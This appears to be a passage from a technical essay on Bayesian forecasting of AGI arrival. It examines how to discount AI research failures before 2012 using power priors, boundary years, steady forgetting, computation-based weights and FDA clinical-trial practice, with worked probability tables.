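Suppose one analyst ignores the old data, a second pools them with the new data at full weight, and a third wants a compromise between the two resulting posteriors. The third analyst scores each candidate distribution by its divergence from the first posterior times 1 − a0, plus its divergence from the second times a0, and chooses the candidate with the lowest score. Ibrahim, Chen and Sinha (2003) proved in *On Optimality Properties of the Power Prior* that this candidate is the posterior from a power prior with weight a0. In the standard example, the first analyst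 has 15 failures on record and the second has 71. With a weight of 0.5, the best compromise is the posterior based on 43 failures, halfway between the two.

*The Power Prior*, a 2015 review by Ibrahim, Chen and colleagues, describes a related result. The economist Arnold Zellner called a rule for processing information 100% efficient if the information in its output equals the information in its inputs. The power prior meets this definition once the old data's input is multiplied by a0. *The relationship between the power prior and hierarchical models* (Chen and Ibrahim, 2006) justifies the power prior differently, by linking it to models that statisticians often use to combine studies.

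These results show that the power prior is a principled way to compromise, but an analyst could also defend a plain weighted average of the two posteriors. The Kullback–Leibler divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and the average is the best compromise if the third analyst reverses the order and measures how far each posterior is from the compromise. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and half weight, both methods give 6.6% for 2050. Under Laplace's rule, the power prior gives 35% and the average gives 42.5%.

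The proofs also take a0 as given. Reznik says the 2003 theorem settled the form of the borrowing but left the amount open. Someone who accepts every proof in this literature can still choose a weight of 0.1 or 0.9, and Bennett and colleagues say the main disadvantage of a fixed weight is that it is difficult to choose before seeing the new data. Treating the weight as uncertain, as Ibrahim and Chen did in the AIDS trial, means the new data can help determine it, but this causes other problems when there are no successes.

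A fixed weight has a practical advantage, which the 2015 review points out: the analyst knows exactly how much of the old data has gone into the result. In an AGI forecast, anyone can check the number of effective failures with a calculator and see the effect of a different weight.

### The ceiling

Discounting can raise a forecast by only a limited amount, however the forecaster justifies it. A weight of 0, the lowest possible, updates the initial prior on the 15 new failures alone. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI is then 4/318, or 1.3%, by the end of 2030 and 24/338, or 7.1%, by the end of 2050. These are the highest forecasts that discounting can produce from that prior, and they are only slightly above the full-weight forecasts.

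Davidson's results for different start dates show the same limit. Moving the start from 1956 to 2000 gives the years in between a weight of 0. With a first-trial probability of 1/50, this change raised his estimate for 2036 from 12% to 19%. With 1/300, the estimate rose from 4.2% to 4.8%, and with 1/1000 it stayed at 1.5%. He concluded that failure so far is not strong evidence for a low probability. In his model, a forecast below about 5% for 2036 would mostly reflect a prior belief that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

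Discounting removes only the pessimism that a forecaster gained by updating on the old record. Davidson suspected that hindsight might have made his first-trial probability too low. If it did, past failures also influenced his choice of N, and a0 doesn't correct for that.

Lowering the weight a0 reduces the chance of AGI assigned to old-era years. It leaves the initial prior unchanged, because that prior describes p, the chance in a new-era year. So although the relative-hazard reading gives new years a higher chance than old ones, a low weight does not express the belief that deep learning brought AGI nearer. A forecaster who moves from full weight to half weight lowers the chance they assign to 1975 but, before looking at the record, assigns the same chance to 2025.

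To express the view that deep learning helped, a forecaster has to raise the first-trial probability. One way to choose the new value is to keep the assumption behind the old one. Davidson derived 1/300 from a 25% chance of AGI within 100 years of effort. If those years are 1956 to 2055, lowering the chance of success in the early years means raising it in the later ones to keep the total at 25%. At half weight, the 56 years before 2012 count as 28 trials and the 44 years from 2012 count in full. That makes 72 effective trials, so a total of 25% requires a first-trial probability of 1/217. At zero weight, only the 44 later years count, and the required probability is 1/133.

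| Discount weight | AGI by 2050, first-trial probability kept at 1/300 | AGI by 2050, century kept at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| 0.5 | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| 0 | 7.1% | 14.0% |

The right-hand column rises much faster, and most of the rise comes from the new prior. Whether a forecaster should use that prior depends on what "100 years of effort" meant. Davidson took the 25% from how long serious fields have needed to reach ambitious goals. If research before 2012 was not a serious attempt at AGI, the century of effort began in 2012, the first-trial probability stays at 1/300, and the left-hand column is correct. If that research was serious but badly equipped, as many of the fields in his list probably were in their early decades, the right-hand column is better. The history of AI seems closer to this second case.

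Even the right-hand column is far below current expectations, such as the Metaculus median of about 2033. With one virtual success and a weight of 0, the chance of AGI by the end of 2033 cannot exceed 32%, whatever the first-trial probability, because the 15 years of failure with deep learning still count. Someone who thinks an even chance by 2033 is reasonable must be relying on something other than discounting old failures, most likely on what recent systems can do.

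### Virtual successes and the weight

The number of virtual successes, v, also controls how much a failure matters, so it interacts with the discount weight. The chance of AGI in the next year is

1/(N + (56 × a0 + 15)/v)

Each old failure adds a0/v to the denominator. This amount is 1 with full weight and one virtual success (a0 = 1, v = 1), and it is still 1 with half weight and half a virtual success (a0 = 0.5, v = 0.5). A forecaster who halves the weight of the old record and also lowers v from 1 to 0.5 therefore cancels the discount.

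The two settings only partly offset each other, because v also affects how much new failures count. In the second case the 15 new failures count as 30, and with a first-trial probability of 1/300 the chance of AGI in 2027 falls from 1/371 to 1/386. To return to 1/371 with half a virtual success, the forecaster needs a discount weight of about 0.37. The forecasts for 2050 are then also nearly the same, at 5.9% and 6.1%.

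The discount's effect therefore depends on how firmly the forecaster held the initial belief. With 10 virtual successes, reducing the weight on old failures from full to zero raises the chance for 2027 only from 1/307 to 1/302. With 0.1 virtual successes, the same change more than doubles the chance, from 1/1010 to 1/450. The effect is modest within Davidson's preferred range for v.

Changing v also alters the belief on which the first-trial probability was based. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, going from one virtual success to half of one cut Davidson's forecast for 2036 from 8.9% to 6.4%, but it also lowered the chance of success in the first century of research from 50% to 43%. He noted that keeping that chance near 50% would require a first-trial probability close to 1/50, which raises the forecast to 8.0%.

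Two forecasters can use quite different settings and give the same probability of AGI arriving in 2027, then diverge as new failures come in. Suppose one uses one virtual success and full weight, and the other uses half a virtual success and a weight of 0.37. Both give a probability of 1/371 for 2027. If AGI has still not arrived after five more years, the first forecaster's probability for the following year is 1/376 and the second's is 1/381, since the second discounts much of the old record but lowers the estimate more for each new failure.

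## Deciding where the old evidence ends

Before choosing a discount weight, a forecaster has to decide which failures count as old. The standard example puts the boundary at the start of 2012, but there are arguments for other years. Choosing a start year can also replace a separate discount, because it amounts to a power prior with weight 0 before the boundary and 1 after.

### Start years from 5000 BC to 2000

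Davidson calculated the chance of AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2020, for five start years. Besides 1956, 2000 and 5000 BC, he tried 1945 (his date for the first digital computer) and 1650 (roughly when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols).

| Start year | First-trial probability 1/50 | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 19% | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
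| 1956 | 12% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 1945 | 11% | 8.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 1650 | 3.7% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 5000 BC | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |

With a first-trial probability of 1/50, the start year changes the forecast by a factor of about eighty. With 1/1,000, the three latest start years all give 1.5%. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, then with one virtual success and 16 years to go, the chance is 16/(N + n + 15), where n is the number of failures. The start year affects only n, which is 20 for a start in 2000 and 75 for a start in 1945. When N is 50, the extra 55 failures raise the denominator from 85 to 140. When N is 1,000, they raise it from 1,035 to 1,090, so the chance barely changes.

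In the 5000 BC row, by contrast, the seven thousand failures far exceed every value of N in the table, so forecasters whose first-trial probabilities differed by a factor of twenty end up almost agreeing.

The start year matters most when a forecast begins with an optimistic assumption. Under Laplace's rule, which starts out optimistic, Davidson's forecast ranged from 7% with a start in 1800 to 43% with a start in 2000. The start year also matters more when a trial is defined as a percentage increase in research effort, because a fast-growing field has more failed trials to discard. With trials defined this way, starting in 2000 raised his central estimate from 8% to 10% and his high estimate from 15% to 25%.

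### Later boundaries

The case for 2000 is that if AGI needs about as much computation as a human brain, nobody could have built it while that much computation was unaffordable. People have long used brain-scale hardware to predict when AGI will arrive. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the mathematician I. J. Good took an estimate of the number of neurons in the brain in 1970, assumed that components would keep shrinking, and projected a machine of human ability by 1993, give or take ten years. That range ended in 2003. Affordable hardware was evidently not enough, so the years since 2000 count as failures for anyone who thought it would be.

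The case for 2012 is that methods, hardware and spending all changed within a few years of the ImageNet result. A boundary in 2017 would mark the transformer, a network design from Google researchers that processes a whole passage of text at once instead of word by word. The design made it practical to train much larger language models, and most of today's leading models use some version of it. A boundary in 2020 would mark OpenAI's GPT-3, which could attempt many tasks from a written description and a few examples. Most earlier systems did only the job their developers had trained them to do, so one could argue that nobody had a general system to improve before then.

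Here is the standard example with each boundary, giving earlier failures no weight:

| Boundary | Failures counted | By 2030 (1/300) | By 2050 (1/300) | By 2050 (1/100) | By 2050 (Laplace) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 71 | 1.1% | 6.1% | 12.4% | 25% |
| 2000 | 27 | 1.2% | 6.9% | 16.0% | 46% |
| 2012 | 15 | 1.3% | 7.1% | 17.4% | 60% |
| 2017 | 10 | 1.3% | 7.2% | 18.0% | 69% |
| 2020 | 7 | 1.3% | 7.3% | 18.5% | 75% |

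Moving the boundary from 2012 to 2020 adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the chance of AGI by 2050 with a first-trial probability of 1/300, but 15 points under Laplace's rule. If the forecaster gives old failures half weight instead of none, the move adds only about 2 points under Laplace's rule, because the equivalent of about 30 failures from before the boundary still counts.

A late boundary also leaves very little evidence. Suppose AGI had a 10% chance of arriving each year. Seven years in a row without AGI would still happen 48% of the time, so the record since 2020 is almost no evidence against that rate. Fifteen such years in a row would happen 21% of the time, and 27 only 6%.

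Even so, a late boundary can't produce the forecasts that many people now hold. The Metaculus median for AGI's arrival is roughly the end of 2033. With the boundary at 2020, the chance of AGI by then is at most 50%, and reaching 50% requires a first-trial probability of nearly 1, which means near certainty that AGI would arrive in 2020.

### A separate weight for each period

A forecaster who finds several boundaries plausible could average the forecasts they give, or could use them all at once. Ye, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis*, describe a power prior for several sets of old data, each with its own weight. With the weights fixed, it is

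π(θ | D0, a0) ∝ L(θ | D01)^a01 × L(θ | D02)^a02 × … × π0(θ)

One suggestion is to divide data from a long period into shorter sets, so that conditions within each set are more alike. For AGI, a forecaster might give the 44 failures from 1956 to 1999 a weight of 0.1, the 12 from 2000 to 2011 a weight of 0.3, the five from 2012 to 2016 a weight of 0.7, and the last ten full weight. That makes 4.4 + 3.6 + 3.5 + 10 = 21.5 effective failures. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2050 is then 7.0%.

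The forecaster now has three discounts to justify instead of one, and the forecast depends only on the total. Shen, Psioda and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Connection Between the Normalized Power Prior and Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, reduce the number of choices by deriving every weight from a single parameter. They applied this to a children's lupus trial that borrowed from two adult trials. In their formula, a larger old trial gets a lower weight per patient, but a trial's age doesn't affect its weight, because the underlying model treats all the trials as interchangeable. That assumption suits two adult lupus trials better than the history of AI, where the main reason to discount evidence from 1960 more than evidence from 2005 is its age.

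### Steady forgetting

One way to use age is to treat every year as its own period and reduce its weight by a fixed percentage for each year that has passed since. If the loss is 5% a year, 2026 counts in full, 2025 counts as 0.95 of a failure, 2024 as 0.9025, and 1956 as 0.028. The 71 weights add up to

(1 − 0.95^71)/(1 − 0.95) = 19.5 effective failures

The 56 old-era failures contribute 8.7 effective failures, and the 15 new ones contribute 10.7. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI is 1.2% by 2030 and 7.0% by 2050. If each failure lost 1% of its weight a year, there would be 51 effective failures, and if each lost 10%, there would be 10.

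This method needs no boundary year, but it assumes that old evidence went out of date as quickly in the 1970s as in the 2010s, which is hard to believe. It also discounts evidence from the deep-learning years. At a discount of 5% a year, the failure to build AGI in 2012 now has less than half its original weight.

The idea comes from time-series forecasting. In 1979 the statistician Jim Q. Smith extended a model for slowly drifting quantities to many kinds of data, including counts of successes and failures. Triantafyllopoulos (2008) explains in *Dynamic generalized linear models for non-Gaussian time series forecasting* that, after each period, the forecaster flattens the whole posterior by raising it to a power slightly below 1, then uses the result as the next period's prior. The method has since spread widely. *Dynamic dependence networks* (2016) describes its use in choosing financial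 portfolios, and *Stochastic optimization methods through statistical whitening* (2026) applies it to optimisation algorithms.

*Bayesian Models of Data Streams with Hierarchical Power Priors* (Masegosa, Nielsen and colleagues, 2017) shows that forgetting at a constant rate is equivalent to applying the power prior repeatedly. It also gives the level at which the total weight settles. With one observation per period and a 5% loss of weight each period, the total settles at 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20 observations.

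Masegosa and colleagues restore the initial prior at every step, so only the data fade, whereas Smith's method makes the initial prior fade too. For a beta distribution with 5% forgetting, Smith's method moves both parameters 5% of the way towards 1 each year. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the first parameter stays at 1. The second starts at 299 and falls to about 27 by the beginning of 2027, even though each failure adds 1 to it. The chance of AGI in 2027 is then 1/28, compared with about 1/320 under Masegosa and colleagues' method. If the forecaster stops forgetting at that point, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 47% under Smith's method and 7% under theirs.

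The whole increase comes from discounting the evidence behind the first-trial probability of 1/300. Davidson based that figure mainly on how long ambitious technologies take to develop, and this evidence has not gone out of date the way a failure from 1960 has. An AGI forecaster should therefore discount only the failures.

Smith's method has a safeguard in that flattening a distribution leaves its most likely value unchanged. Here the most likely value of p is 0 throughout, but the forecast depends on the mean of p, which flattening raises.

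### Forgetting during the forecast period

The 7.0% figure for 2050 keeps every weight at its value at the end of 2026. But a forecaster who believes in steady forgetting would keep discounting old evidence after that date. If AGI has still not arrived by the end of 2040, the failure of 2026 will count for only 0.49. Combining the chances this forecaster would give in each future year produces a forecast of 7.2% by 2050. The two forecasts use the same rule and the same record, and the gap between them is trivial with a first-trial probability of 1/300. Under Laplace's rule, however, the forecast is 54% with fixed weights and 68% with continued discounting.

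The conflict arises because fixed weights treat p as constant from now on, but forgetting makes sense only if p can change. Statisticians have the same problem with continuous quantities. *Discounting*, a set of lecture notes from Durham University, compares the uncertainty from discounting at every future step with the uncertainty the underlying model implies. For a quantity with no trend and a 5% discount, discounting at every step multiplies the variance by 3.4 over 24 steps, while the model implies a factor of 2.3. The usual remedy is to discount once, work out how much variance that adds, and add the same amount at each later step.

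Forgetting works better as a way to update than as a description of the future. Irie and Aktekin (2025), in *On non-stationarity of the Poisson gamma state space models*, proved that the average forecast of a related model for counts stays the same however far ahead one looks, while the variance grows without limit. Grunwald, Hamza and Hyndman (1997), in *Some Properties and Generalizations of Non‐negative Bayesian Time Series Models*, found that almost every series generated by models like Smith's settles to a constant, which makes the models unsuitable for many uses.

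Reading the discount weight as a relative hazard raises a bigger difficulty. If the failure of 1956 counts for 0.028 because AGI was only 0.028 times as likely to arrive that year as in 2026, the hazard has grown by slightly over 5% a year for seventy years. A forecaster who believes this needs a reason to expect the growth to stop in 2026. If it continues, the 24 years to 2050 count as 48.5 trials, and the chance of AGI by then is 13.2%, almost double the original figure.

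A forecaster who merely doubts that old failures are relevant has no reason to expect this growth. The two interpretations of the weight therefore lead to different forecasts, and the forecaster has to choose between them. The simplest consistent choice is to fix the weights on the day of the forecast and treat p as constant afterwards. Anyone who thinks the hazard is rising should model the rise explicitly, for example by measuring trials in computation instead of years.

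### Moving the boundary after each advance

Suppose a forecaster starts in 1956 with a first-trial probability of 1/20 and decides every eight years that AI has entered a new era, so that earlier failures no longer count. This forecaster's probability of AGI in the coming year never falls below 1/27, however long the failures continue. Without the resets, the probability for 2027 would be 1/91.

Resetting also hides a poor track record, because in 2026 this forecaster can truthfully say that only seven failures count against their current view. If we multiply the chances of failure they gave for each of the 71 years, we find that they gave the actual record a probability of only 4%. A forecaster who started with the same belief and never reset would have given it 21%.

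AI has had enough real advances to make such resets tempting. In the 1980s many companies invested in expert systems, which applied rules taken from human specialists, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion. Steady forgetting has the same defect in a milder form. With a 5% loss, the total cannot exceed 20 effective failures, so another century without AGI would leave the forecast almost unchanged.

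The obvious reply is that some breaks are real. A forecaster who never reset would end up using the 5000 BC start date in Davidson's table, but nobody would treat the ancient Greeks' lack of electric light as evidence that Edison would fail.

A good case for a boundary has to identify something that AGI requires and that researchers lacked before the boundary date. A common argument for a late boundary is that nobody could have built AGI in, say, 2018. This is probably true, but in hindsight it seems just as true of 2024 and every other year that ended without AGI, so applying the argument consistently would mean discarding the whole record.

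In one example from his work on computation, Davidson supposed that the first AGI would need at least as much computing power as a human brain, and that its developers would have to run it for at least two weeks to find and fix faults. He estimated that this would take about 10^21 operations. On these assumptions, no project could have succeeded before developers used that much computation on a single system, so earlier failures are not evidence about later chances. Davidson called the assumptions speculative, but they set a numerical threshold, and a forecaster who writes it down in advance can't move it after the next impressive release.

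The forecaster should also apply the same test to the whole history of AI. If the arrival of a dominant new design justifies a boundary in 2017, it probably justifies several earlier ones, and what followed those is also evidence. Someone who accepts new starts in 1956, 2000, 2012, 2017 and 2020 must count four eras that ended without AGI. Laplace's rule, applied to eras instead of years, gives the current era a 1 in 6 chance of producing AGI. This calculation is crude because the eras differ in length and Laplace's rule is too optimistic at the start, but it uses the evidence that the resets discard. The same rule applied to years, with a boundary at 2020, gives a 75% chance of AGI by 2050.

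2012 may be too early by the first test. In 2021 Davidson described the date implied by his two-week assumption as very recent, and GPT-3 had passed the threshold by a factor of about 300. A forecaster who accepts that assumption has a principled reason to prefer a date around 2017. A forecaster who doubts it can keep 2012, when methods changed most clearly, and give the earlier failures some weight in case the break was less complete than it seems.

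## Choosing the discount weight

With the boundary at 2012, a forecaster still has to decide how much the 56 failures before it count. For a record with no successes, the discount weight a0 is the average yearly chance of AGI from 1956 to 2011 divided by the average yearly chance from 2012 on. Both chances may be tiny, but someone who thinks AGI was nearly impossible in 2015 still has to decide how much less likely it was in 1965.

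### How relevant the old failures are

The best argument for a low weight is how little computing power AI researchers used in the old era. Extrapolating back from today's largest training runs at the growth rates Epoch AI and others report gives roughly 10^17 operations for the largest run at the end of 2011. Davidson used his colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate that matching the brain's performance takes about 10^15 operations a second. On these figures, the largest training run at the end of the old era was equivalent to less than two minutes of brain activity.

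Fewer people also worked on the problem in the old era. If the field grew throughout at 11% a year, the rate Davidson used, an average new-era year had about 14 times as many researchers as an average old one. Much of the old effort also went into methods that the field has since dropped. The failure of hand-written rules to produce AGI in the 1980s is poor evidence about what a large neural network can do.

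One argument against giving the old evidence a low weight is that the early researchers had the same goal, and something they lacked may still be missing. A forecaster who chooses a low weight assumes they know what held those researchers back, and people have been wrong about this before. I. J. Good thought the obstacle was hardware, but AGI did not follow when brain-scale hardware became affordable. If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet, the extra computation since 2012 has improved the odds less than it seems.

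Drug development offers a rough parallel. The FDA's 2026 draft guidance suggests that after several failed trials or development programmes for closely related drugs, it would be natural to doubt the next one, and that a company could build this doubt into its prior, though it notes that this has not been standard practice. The parallel supports giving past AI failures a high weight only if deep learning is closely related to earlier approaches. Deep learning shares an aim with expert systems but hardly any techniques, so the old failures are better evidence that the problem is hard than that the current method will fail.

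The case for a low weight seems stronger, but the record of overconfidence is a good reason not to set it to zero. A forecaster might give 80% to the view that an old year was worth a tenth of a new one and 20% to the view that the two were equal, which makes the average weight 0.28. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, that average gives a 6.8% chance of AGI by 2050. Carrying both views through the whole calculation gives the same result.

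### How many new-era years is the old record worth?

The most direct way to set the weight, a0, is to ask how many years of research at the new era's average level would have had the same chance of producing AGI as the whole period from 1956 to 2011. Dividing the answer by 56 gives the weight. An answer of 15 years, for example, gives a weight of 0.27 and makes the old record count as much as the new one.

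This is the effective sample size that medical statisticians use to describe a prior. The FDA guidance recommends it because people may understand a number of patients more easily than the parameters of a model. It also suggests comparing that number with the size of the new trial, for which the equivalent here is 15.

A forecaster can test the answer by asking how likely it is that AGI, had it arrived between 1956 and 2026, would have come before 2012. If the old record is worth W new-era years and the chance of arrival in any one year is small, this probability is W/(W + 15).

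| Old record is worth | Discount weight | Chance that AGI, had it arrived by 2026, would have come before 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 new-era years | 0.05 | 17% |
| 5 | 0.09 | 25% |
| 15 | 0.27 | 50% |
| 28 | 0.5 | 65% |
| 56 | 1 | 79% |

A weight of one half implies odds of almost two to one that AGI would have come in the era of two-minute training runs. Many people who would accept that weight as a moderate compromise would reject those odds, and they should then lower the weight. Hindsight also affects how people judge the odds, since they all know what deep learning went on to do.

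Clinical researchers have formal procedures for collecting judgements like these, two of which Ji (2026) describes in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a facilitator helps a group of experts agree on a single distribution. In Delphi-style exercises, experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of the answers and revise their own over several rounds. Ji warns that experts tend to be overconfident and to anchor on the first number they hear. A forecaster who asks "how many of the 56 years should count?" gives them 56 as an anchor, which the question about AGI arriving before 2012 at least avoids.

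### Deriving the weight from computation

A forecaster can calculate the weight from the inputs to AI research instead of asking for a judgement about it. In the computation version of Davidson's model, every 1% increase in the largest training run has the same chance of producing AGI. The chance of AGI in a given year therefore depends on how fast the largest run grew that year, so the weight a0 is the old era's average growth rate, in orders of magnitude per year, divided by the new era's.

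Davidson started the count in 1956 with the computation one dollar would buy, about 650,000 operations on his price figures. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, which is 21 orders of magnitude more. Suppose that roughly 12 of those orders came in the 56 old years and 9 in the 15 new ones. The old rate is then 12/56, or 0.21 orders of magnitude a year, and the new rate is 9/15, or 0.60. Dividing the old rate by the new one gives a weight of 0.36.

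Measured growth rates give a slightly lower figure. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) found that training computation doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every 6 months after deep learning took off, a ratio of 0.30. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which is a little faster. A year of fivefold growth contains 162 increases of 1%, and a year at the pre-2010 pace contains 42.

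If training compute doubled every 6 months from 2012 to 2019 and grew fivefold a year from 2020 to 2026, it grew by 9.7 orders of magnitude over the 15 years of the new era. At one doubling every 20 months, it grew by 10.1 orders of magnitude over the 56 years of the old era. The weight is the old era's average annual growth divided by the new era's, (10.1/56)/(9.7/15), or 0.28. Epoch AI's range for recent growth changes the weight only slightly, to 0.30 for fourfold growth a year and 0.26 for sixfold.

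So the computing data suggest a weight of about 0.3. The exact growth rates hardly affect this figure, but the assumption that every 1% increase in computation has the same chance of producing AGI matters far more. Under that assumption, going from one million operations to ten million in the 1950s was as likely to produce AGI as going from 10^25 to 10^26. Davidson chose percentage increases because he was unsure of even the order of magnitude of computation that AGI would take, but nobody is that unsure. A forecaster who rules out any training run smaller than one second of brain activity keeps only the last two of the old era's ten orders of magnitude, which lowers the weight to about 0.06. A forecaster who accepts Davidson's threshold of 10^21 operations, equivalent to two weeks of brain activity, gives the old era no weight.

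The largest training run may also be the wrong thing to measure. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Dividing nine months by the old 20-month doubling time gives a weight of 0.45. This comparison is crude because it covers less than three years and compares chip sales with single training runs.

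Anyone who weights old years by growth in computation has to weight future years the same way. If the largest training run grows only 2.5-fold a year in future, the recent pace for chips, each future year counts as about 0.6 of an average new-era year, and the 24 years to 2050 count as 14.8 trials. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and a0 at 0.3, this lowers the chance of AGI by 2050 from 6.8% to 4.3%. With future years at full weight, raising a0 from 0 to 1 lowers the chance only from 7.1% to 6.1%.

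### Deriving the weight from researcher numbers

The data on researchers are much worse. Davidson found no source that reported the growth rate of the number of AI researchers. Counts of researchers at particular times, conference attendance and numbers of papers suggested growth of anywhere from 3% to 21% a year. He settled on 11%, the growth rate of published papers over two decades, mostly before 2012.

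If each 1% increase in research effort has the same chance of producing AGI, the weight depends on how fast effort grew in each era. If it grew at 11% a year in both, every year contains the same number of trials and the weight is 1. If it grew at 4.3% a year in the old era, the long-run average for American research, and at 11% in the new one, the weight is 0.4. These data don't rule out either weight.

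The weight also depends on whether a trial is defined as a percentage increase in total work or as an absolute amount of work. If each year of one researcher's work has the same chance of producing AGI, steady growth of 11% gives a weight of 0.07, because so much of the work is recent. Davidson preferred percentages because of a pattern from the economics of innovation. In many fields the number of researchers has grown exponentially while technology has improved at a roughly constant rate, so each extra researcher seems to add less than the one before. This is decent evidence against setting the weight as low as 0.07 based on the growth in research alone.

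But if the count of research years started from nothing in 1956, the total grew enormously in percentage terms during the first decade. Even without the first year, an average old year then contains 1.4 times as many trials as a new one, which puts the weight above the power prior's limit of 1.

| What has the same chance of producing AGI each time | Weight of an old year |
|---|---|
| 1% increase in the largest training run | 0.26–0.36 |
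| The same, ignoring runs below one second of brain activity | 0.06 |
| 1% more research effort, growing 11% a year throughout | 1 |
| 1% more research effort, growing 4.3% a year and then 11% | 0.4 |
| One researcher's work for a year, with the field growing 11% a year throughout | 0.07 |

Together, the inputs are consistent with almost any weight. The computing figures deserve the most trust because the data are better and computation changed the most around 2012. But if people's ideas are the bottleneck, the researcher figures imply that the old years could deserve a weight well above 0.3.

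### Borrowing Davidson's method for the distant past

Davidson had a similar problem with the years before 1956, which he weighted by world population, economic growth or technological progress. He scaled the weights to average 1 over 1956 to 2020, then summed those of all the earlier years, which gave 168, 220 and 139 trials respectively. He used growth in French income per head as a proxy for technological progress. He thought technological progress was the most relevant of the three and population the easiest to measure.

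All three measures gave similar forecasts because each gives an ancient year very little weight. Even with Laplace's first-trial probability of 1/2, the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020, was between 5.3% and 7.3%. Ignoring the years before 1956 raised it to 20%.

The same procedure can set a0 if the forecaster scales the weights so that the new era averages 1. World population averaged just under 5 billion in the old era and nearly 8 billion in the new one, which gives a weight of about 0.6. The French measure fails because French incomes grew much faster in the decades after 1956 than they have since 2012, so an old year would count for more than a new one. General economic progress can't separate 1990 from 2020, because the relevant difference between those years was in computer chips, though it can separate the Bronze Age from the 20th century.

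Davidson's totals also look too high once the forecaster discounts the old era. If the years up to 2011 get a weight of 0.3, an average year between 1956 and 2020 is worth about 0.4 of a new-era year, so his lowest total, 139 trials, is worth about 55 new-era years. The old era, the first 56 years of AI research, is worth only 17 new-era years. Few people would believe that the world before computers had three times as good a chance of producing AGI as those 56 years of research.

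Only the procedure carries over from his method. The forecaster picks a quantity that tracks progress towards AGI, scales it to average 1 in the reference period, and adds up its values outside that period. For the old era, the best available quantity is probably growth in computation, which again gives a weight of about 0.3.

### The guide value from hierarchical models

Chen and Ibrahim derived a weight from the hierarchical model, which is how statisticians usually combine studies. In this model, each study has its own true average, drawn from a common distribution. The more these averages vary, the less we can learn about one study from another.

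Suppose an old trial and a new one both measure how far a drug lowers blood pressure. The true average effect is θ0 in the old trial and θ in the new one. Both are draws from a normal distribution with variance τ² and an unknown mean. Within each trial, patients vary around that trial's true average with variance σ². The old trial has n0 patients.

The old trial's observed average estimates θ with an error whose variance is σ²/n0 + 2τ². The first term is the variance of the error in estimating θ0 from a limited number of patients. The second is the variance of the difference between θ0 and θ, which are independent draws.

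The power prior ignores the difference between the trials and acts as if the old one had only a0 × n0 patients, which gives a variance of σ²/(a0 × n0). The two methods agree if these variances are equal:

σ²/(a0 × n0) = σ²/n0 + 2τ²

Multiplying both sides by n0/σ² gives 1/a0 = 1 + 2n0τ²/σ², and so

a0 = 1/(1 + 2n0τ²/σ²)

If the trials have the same true average, τ² is 0 and the weight is 1. Chen and Ibrahim proved that this weight makes the two methods give the same results for the new trial if the analyst starts with no opinion about the common centre.

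A larger old trial gets a lower weight per patient. It counts as a0 × n0 patients, which equals n0/(1 + 2n0τ²/σ²). This number rises with n0 but never reaches σ²/(2τ²). If that limit is 25, an old trial of 56 patients counts as 17, one of 560 counts as 24 and one of 5,600 counts as just under 25. The limit exists because even a huge old trial, which estimates θ0 almost exactly, can't show how far θ is from θ0. Chen and Ibrahim considered this discounting of large trials desirable, since old data should not dominate a result just because there are a lot of them.

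In the two AIDS trials, estimating the variance between studies along with the other parameters gave a guide value of 0.415. The 823 old patients then count as 342, still nearly twice the 183 new ones. At that weight, the 95% interval for the drug's effect ran from −0.72 to 0.04, which just includes zero. At full weight, it ran from −0.65 to −0.11, entirely below zero. Ibrahim and colleagues advise treating guide values like this only as a starting point.

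The formula is an even rougher approximation for AGI. It is exact for normal data and approximately right for other kinds when the samples are large and the likelihood is roughly bell-shaped. The likelihood of an unbroken run of failures is not bell-shaped, because it is highest at a success rate of zero and falls from there. The forecaster also cannot measure τ², because there is only one old era and one new one, and neither has a success from which to estimate its rate.

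The limit is still useful for choosing the weight. If the limit is K, then a0 = K/(K + n0). A forecaster who would never count the old record as more than 25 new-era years, however long it had gone on, should use 25/(25 + 56), or 0.31. A limit of 10 years gives 0.15.

Limiting how much the old years can count can conflict with treating the weight as a relative hazard. Suppose AI research had begun in 1856 and failed for 156 years before deep learning. At a fixed relative hazard of 0.3, those failures would count as 47 new-era years. With a limit of 25 new-era years, they would count as 22. The fixed ratio suits a forecaster who is fairly sure how much worse the old years were, and the limit suits one who doubts that the two eras are closely related. For AGI, though, the limit is a choice rather than a mathematical result, because if the two hazards differ by an unknown factor, a long enough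 run of old failures can keep lowering the estimate of the new hazard without any limit.

### How clinical statisticians defend a weight

The FDA gives no formula for the weight in its nonbinding draft guidance. It asks companies to justify the weight they choose, starting with the relevance of the old data. They should compare the patients, treatments and outcome measures in the old and new studies, and consider how old the data are and whether medical care has changed since. FDA reviewers accepted adult results as relevant to children for two diabetes drugs, empagliflozin and linagliptin. The disease progresses differently in children, but the underlying biology is similar.

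By the same criteria, the old AI record is comparable in outcome, since AGI means the same thing in both eras, but in nearly nothing else. The methods and hardware have changed, and half the record is more than 40 years old. An FDA reviewer would probably allow some borrowing from it but object to giving it full weight.

Under the guidance, companies should also search for all relevant evidence, including evidence against their drug, and explain what they left out. This rule also suits AGI forecasting. A forecaster who discounts the years before 2012 because computers were slow should also report how often people have blamed slow computers before.

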